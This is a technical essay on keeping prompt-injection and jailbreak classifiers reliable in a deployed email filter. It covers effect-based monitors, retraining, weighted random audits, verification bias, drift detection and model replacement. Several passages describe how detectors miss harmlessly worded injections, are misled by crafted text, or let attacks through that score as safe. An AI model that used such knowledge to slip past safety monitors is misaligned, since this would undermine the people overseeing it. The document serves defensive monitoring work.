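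Identifying jailbreaks by their effects can catch many that a text classifier misses. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that does this in *JailbreaksOverTime*. If a model's reply looks harmful, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, and raises an alarm if the replies cover at least five kinds of harm. They compared it with a text classifier on two kinds of automatically generated attack that the classifier had not seen in training. Among attacks that produced harmful replies, the monitor caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the classifier caught 10% and 14%.

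On familiar jailbreaks, adding the monitor raised detection only from 99.8% to 99.9%. The monitor also needs the model's reply, so it works best as an alarm for analysts. It may not work on prompt injections, since an assistant tricked into forwarding an inbox may produce no harmful text.

A classifier can also draw its evidence from the model's internal representations. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on these representations using 18 datasets. At the same false-positive rate, the probes caught more indirect attacks than Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard. But they were less accurate on unfamiliar data. One probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 on test examples from its training datasets to 0.912 on a new dataset. Several standard remedies, including adversarial training and reweighting the examples, failed to close the gap.

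A detector with a different architecture can still miss the same kind of attack. Qwen2.5-7B works differently from the three small detectors in *Confidently Wrong*, but like them, it missed harmlessly worded injections most often. Its errors differed from theirs in other cases. Text written to mislead Qwen raised its miss rate from 71% to 81% but lowered the 86M Prompt Guard's from 56% to 4%.

### Retraining on new attacks

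There is good evidence that retraining helps against attacks that change gradually. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from ten months of 2023. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained it every week, using its own classifications as labels, the miss rate over the whole period fell from about 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining with human labels gave the same result.

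The method depends on the classifier recognising most new attacks before each update. If it confidently misses an attack, that attack enters the training set labelled as benign. This may be why the retrained classifier still caught so few of the automatically generated attacks. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt to the classifier. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a classifier that started with only a week of human-labelled data caught slightly fewer jailbreaks when retrained on its own verdicts than when not retrained (97.5% against 98.0%). At a rate of 0.3%, it caught more with retraining (97.3% against 95.5%).

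A few correct examples can fix a specific weakness quickly. When Yang and colleagues updated their guard one jailbreak at a time, it typically reached its best detection rate on a new kind of attack after two examples. They used only jailbreaks that the novelty detector had correctly flagged, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the guard also learns from false alarms.

In a cascade, the easiest labels to collect are the reviewers' decisions, but these cover only the uncertain band. Piet and colleagues tested a similar restriction by retraining a classifier on only the most uncertain half of each week's data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it then caught 97.8% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% when it trained on all the data and 98.0% when it was never retrained. They used the classifier's own labels, and reviewers' labels would probably work better. But reviewers can't label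 the attacks that the filter confidently scored as safe unless the team also sends them some of the inputs it allowed, for example through random audits.

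## Auditing and recalibrating a running cascade

Reviewers judge each of the 800 emails the filter defers in a day, but nobody checks the 98,550 it allows or the 650 it blocks. A team that recalibrates only on the reviewers' judgments learns nothing new about the other 99.2% of its traffic.

The same problem arises wherever a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a judge learns whether a defendant reoffends only if the judge releases them. In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained on such outcomes estimates P(Y | X, D=1) instead of P(Y | X), where D=1 marks the cases with a known outcome. In a cascade, those are the deferred inputs. Because the filter defers emails based on score alone, the verdicts are a fair sample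 of emails with scores inside the band. They can be used to check whether a score of 0.3 corresponds to a 30% probability, but not to check a score of 0.01, which falls outside the band.

### Good calibration inside the band

Suppose that emails in the deferral band with scores from 0.2 to 0.5 average 0.28, and those from 0.5 to 0.8 average 0.61. Attacks make up 27% of the first group and 60% of the second, so the ECE on deferred emails is about 0.01, which is excellent. Now suppose the new style of injection from the previous section adds 500 emails a day, all scoring 0.01.

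| Measure | Ordinary day | With the new attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| ECE on deferred emails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Deferral rate | 0.80% | 0.80% |
| Block rate | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| Emails scoring below 0.05 | 97.55% | 97.56% |
| Attacks among allowed emails | 0.10% | 0.61% |

Only the last row changes noticeably, and the team can't compute it without labels for allowed emails.

Refitting the calibration function on the band's labels can make calibration worse. Platt scaling would extrapolate a curve fitted to logits between −1.39 and 1.39 down to −4.6 and below. Isotonic regression usually gives every score below the band the value of its lowest step. Here it would assign about 0.2 to a group of emails in which one in 1,000 is an attack.

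### Random audits and weighted labels

The remedy is to review a random sample of the emails that the filter decides alone. Each label then gets a weight of one divided by the probability of selecting that email, so that it stands for all the similar emails that nobody checked. If the team audits 100 allowed emails and 50 blocked ones a day, an allowed email has a weight of 985.5 and a blocked one a weight of 13. Deferred emails all go to review, so their weight is 1. After 50 ordinary days, with accurate verdicts, the team might have these results:

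| Decision | Emails | Reviewed | Attacks found | Weight | Estimated attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Allow | 4,927,500 | 5,000 | 5 | 985.5 | 4,928 |
| Defer | 40,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 | 1 | 15,000 |
| Block | 32,500 | 2,500 | 2,308 | 13 | 30,004 |

Without weights, the first stage appears to have allowed five of 17,313 attacks, or 0.03%. With weights, the estimate is 4,928 of 49,932, or 9.9%, close to the true rate of 10%. The team also multiplies each label's loss by that label's weight when refitting the calibration function.

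The weights are correct only if the team knows the probability that each item was selected for labeling, which changes whenever the team changes a threshold or the audit budget. *PinSieve* (2026), a production system for checking content quality, therefore records each label's source (escalation or audit) and the audit probability.

### Verification bias in medical testing

Medical researchers have studied the same error, called verification bias, since at least the 1980s. Doctors usually order a biopsy only after an abnormal scan, so few people with a normal scan learn whether it missed something. A review of 112 studies in major medical journals found the bias in 54% of them, according to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*.

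*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a worked example with 500 patients. Of 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling the biopsy results up to each full group gives about 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the scan detects only 57%.

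But the corrected figure is unstable because it depends on very few missed cancers. If the sample had contained two missed cancers instead of five, the estimate would be 77%, and with one it would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86.

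The email audit has the same weakness. Its estimate of 9.9% is based on five attacks, and the 95% interval is about 3% to 20%. If the audit had found no attacks, the estimate would have been zero.

Corrections of this kind usually assume that who gets checked depends only on the test result and other recorded facts, which statisticians call missing at random. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) develops methods under this assumption. Doctors may violate the assumption by ordering a biopsy because a patient looks ill, if they don't record that impression. A safety team can guarantee that the assumption holds by auditing randomly chosen cases, but it can't treat complaints and appeals as a random sample.

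### How many allowed emails to audit

Suppose retraining has reduced the share of attacks among allowed emails to 0.05%, or about 49 a day, and the team wants to know if it rises to 0.2%, or about 197. A sample of 5,000 allowed emails would contain 2.5 attacks on average before the rise and 10 after it. If the team raises an alarm when it finds six or more, it has a 4.2% chance of a false alarm and a 93% chance of catching the rise.

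A team that wants an answer every day therefore has to audit about 5,000 emails a day, more than six times the 800 its reviewers already read. If it can't audit that many, it can collect the 5,000 over several days and raise the alarm as soon as it finds the sixth attack. The figures in the table are for a rise that starts at the beginning of the collection period.

| Audits a day | Days to audit 5,000 | Average days to the sixth attack | Extra attacks allowed by then |
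|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 100 | 60 | 8,900 |
| 100 | 50 | 30 | 4,400 |
| 500 | 10 | 6 | 890 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.6 | 90 |

At 100 audits a day, false alarms would come about once every three years, which is rarer than necessary. An alarm set at four attacks would go off after 20 days on average, with a false alarm about every seven months.

If the reviewers have time for only 800 emails a day, those 100 audits take up an eighth of their time. The team can free that time by lowering the upper threshold so that the filter blocks the 100 highest-scoring deferred emails without review. At most about 40 of those emails are harmless, which is a modest loss given that the audits are the only measurement of what gets through.

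These calculations assume that auditors never mistake a harmless email for an attack. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, show how much such mistakes matter when violations are rare. If the auditor catches a share r of violations and wrongly flags a share f of harmless content, a true rate θ appears as

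measured rate = rθ + f(1−θ).

At a true rate of 0.1%, a reviewer false-positive rate (f) of only 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. In the email audit, the same f adds five false detections to each sample of 5,000, enough to set off most alarms set at six detections. The fallible reviewer's f of 10% would add 500. The team can solve the formula for the true rate, θ, but at an f of 10%, chance variation in the measured rate is more than three times the rise the team wants to detect.

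A second check solves most of this problem, because only the flagged emails need one. A language model could label 5,000 emails a day and pass the few it flags to a person, which is about eight a day at an f of 0.1%. The model should differ from the first stage, or it may miss the same attacks.

### Auditing high scores more often

Dobi and colleagues describe a system of this kind that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year, with between 10,000 and 100,000 model-labelled items a day in typical configurations. It measures the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. The chance of selecting an item is proportional to

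w = C^ν (s^γ + ε),

where C is its number of views, s its risk score from the existing safety models, and ν and γ set how much each one counts. The small constant ε keeps every item eligible. Each label then gets a weight of one over its selection probability, so the scores affect the precision of the estimate but don't bias it.

With ν and γ set to 1, samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. In a simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was at 1, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

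A similar split for the original email filter would assign half of 100 daily audits to the 1,000 emails scoring between 0.05 and 0.2, where 8% are attacks. Those 50 audits would find about four attacks a day, while a uniform daily sample of 100 allowed emails finds one attack in that range every ten days. But the new injections that score 0.01 are among the remaining emails, which would get only 50 audits, so the first one would turn up after about four days instead of two. Sampling by score measures familiar misses more efficiently but takes longer to find confident ones, so a safety team should reserve a fixed share of its audits for a sample that ignores the score.

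### What the daily signals can mean

Audits are slow, so teams also watch daily signals that need no extra labelling. Each signal has several possible explanations. The reversal rate below is the share of deferred emails on which the reviewer disagrees with the verdict the first stage would have given at a cutoff of 0.5. It is about 35% for the email filter.

| Signal | A rise can mean | A fall can mean |
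|---|---|---|
| Deferral rate | More borderline attacks, a new kind of harmless email, or an attempt to flood the queue | Easier traffic, or attacks that now score as safe |
| Reversal rate | Scores that no longer match the traffic, or a change of reviewers | A better first stage, or reviewers who have started to follow its verdict |
| Successful appeals | More harmless emails blocked, or an easier way to appeal | Fewer wrong blocks, or senders who have given up |

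A deferral rate can also stay level because two changes cancel out. Suppose attackers reword 200 of the 300 attacks in the band so that they score 0.01, and a new company newsletter adds 200 harmless emails to the band on the same day. The filter still defers 800 emails, but the share that reviewers block falls from 42% to 21%. The team should therefore track reviewers' verdicts as well as the number of deferred emails.

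Appeals reveal only errors that somebody notices. A customer may complain about a missing email, but the victim of a successful injection may never learn of it. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the measured rate of violations and confirmed user reports.

The distribution of first-stage scores gives an earlier warning of large changes. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference sample and raises an alarm if the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds a threshold. When a stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to unfamiliar and mostly harmful ones, the monitor usually raised an alarm within about 25 to 95 inputs.

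Real attacks seldom replace all the ordinary traffic. In a simulation where the new source supplied a constant share of inputs, the monitor detected it only when that share was at least 20%. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a 4% share but took about 930 inputs. The new injections in the email example make up only 0.5% of traffic. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless traffic came from several sources, such as code and creative writing, and fell to 2.6% after Leong reset the threshold on representative traffic. Two runs of the same CUSUM test gave contradictory false-alarm rates.

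Attacks that score as safe are the hardest to detect. When Leong streamed 22 attacks that had fooled a DeBERTa classifier, a monitor of that classifier's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Comparing its scores with those of a second classifier worked better. In a larger test, disagreement with Llama Guard flagged 37 of 49 attacks that DeBERTa had scored as safe. The alarm threshold also flagged 5% of clean inputs. That would mean about 5,000 flagged emails a day, so disagreement is more useful for choosing extra audits than for deferring emails.

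Breaking signals down by language, customer or attachment type can reveal a change that doesn't show up in the totals. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for moderating toxic comments, combines several monitors because one kind of abuse can increase while the overall mix of text changes only modestly.

If the second stage is a language model, the team should also count empty replies. Leong found that three reasoning models returned no valid score for any of 100 inputs when their output limit was 16 tokens, because they used up the limit before answering. Software that treats an empty reply as a default score would record 100 normal verdicts. One of the models, o3, needed about 46 tokens to answer half of the harmless inputs and 117 to answer half of the harmful ones.

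### How quickly current filters age

The best measurement over time is still from Piet and colleagues, whose fixed classifier got steadily worse over nine months of 2023. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) provides more recent evidence from a commercial guardrail that the security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. Between April and June, monitoring found threats getting past it. The developers selected six of these, three new jailbreak techniques and three kinds of harmful content that the model had not covered, and trained six new versions in succession.

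This shows that a guardrail can need new training data within three months, but not how fast its overall miss rate grew, because the developers chose the six threats for being difficult. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that every guard it tested did worse on novel prompts than on public benchmarks, and the least affected guard dropped by 6.5 percentage points. Part of that gap may come from benchmark prompts in the training data, which would have inflated the benchmark scores, rather than from the guards' difficulty with unfamiliar attacks.

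### Choosing what to update

A change in traffic doesn't always call for a new model. The weighted labels can show which part of the cascade has stopped working.

| What the team finds | What to change |
|---|---|
| The odds of an attack have changed by the same factor at every score | The prevalence correction |
| Scores are wrong by varying amounts, but higher scores still mean more attacks | The calibration function |
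| Scores are right, but costs, reviewers' error rates or capacity have changed | The thresholds |
| Missed attacks score no higher than ordinary harmless emails | The classifier, through retraining |

If attackers send twice as many emails of the same kinds, the odds that an email is an attack double at every score, and the team adds 0.69 to each logit. An email that used to score 0.11 now scores 0.2 and goes to review. The thresholds stay the same, but the review queue grows.

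The same correction would be wrong for the new injections. They increase the total number of attacks by half but leave the odds inside the band unchanged. Adding a constant would make accurate scores in the band too high, and it would raise injections scoring 0.01 only to 0.015. A refit wouldn't help much either, because it can't separate the injections from harmless emails with the same score. The team has to retrain, and meanwhile it can block the specific pattern or defer emails that contain it.

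Audits also limit how often the team can usefully refit the calibration function. After 50 days, the team has about 40,000 labels from the band but perhaps five attacks from below it. A flexible function would overfit those five scores, so the team should treat all the lowest scores as one group until more labels arrive. It should also test the new function on weighted labels from a later period, then recompute the thresholds.

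Recalibrating without new labels can easily fail. Leong tried to recover the reliability of four classifiers by giving more weight to old labelled examples that resembled recent inputs. For three of them, the method separated old inputs from new ones perfectly, so it gave every old example the same minimum weight and had almost no effect. Compressing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 numbers restored much of the lost reliability for two classifiers under one kind of change. All the old examples in this test were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the results are weak evidence about gradual drift.

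### Replacing the first stage

A new version of a classifier can give the same email a different score, so the old thresholds and calibration function no longer apply. When OpenAI replaced its moderation model, it calibrated the new scores to reflect the likelihood that content falls in each category (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*). OpenAI warned in a guide to the service that policies based on scores "may need recalibration over time". In the developer forum thread *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, adharbertwork complained of too many flags after the change, and another user replied that everyone would have to reset their thresholds.

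The problem can arise even if the classifier stays the same, because some filters read the internal representation of the language model they protect, and an update to that model changes their input. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such updates by adding random noise to the representations of toxic and harmless comments. The AUROC of a fixed classifier fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, no better than chance, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. It made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8, so a cascade that defers only scores between 0.2 and 0.8 would not have deferred most of them.

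Sahoo and colleagues probably simulated a much larger change than they suggest. They describe noise of size 0.02 as a rotation of about one degree, but their formula for random noise applies 0.02 to each of 896 dimensions. The total noise therefore has a length of about 0.6, against a representation of length 1, which gives a rotation of about 30 degrees. They also tested no real model updates. Their advice to check the classifier on labelled data at every update is still sound, since confidence alone would not have revealed the failure.

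A team can prepare for a replacement by running the new version alongside the old one for a week without acting on its outputs. Setting the new thresholds at the same ranks keeps the queue at about 800 emails, but doesn't show whether those are the right ones to defer. Suppose the new version would defer 100 emails a day that the old one allows. The random audit covers about one of those every ten days. The team should review all 100, along with the emails that the new version would allow and the old one defers or blocks.

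Emails that both versions allow still need the random audit, because both may miss the same attacks. The change should also be easy to undo. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a non-safety system that checks about 300 items a week, drawn from every type of decision. When the labels show drift, its developers adjust the model's instructions, have a person approve them before release, and keep the previous version ready. For a cascade, the previous version must include the old calibration function and both thresholds, because the old classifier's scores have their intended meaning only with those settings.
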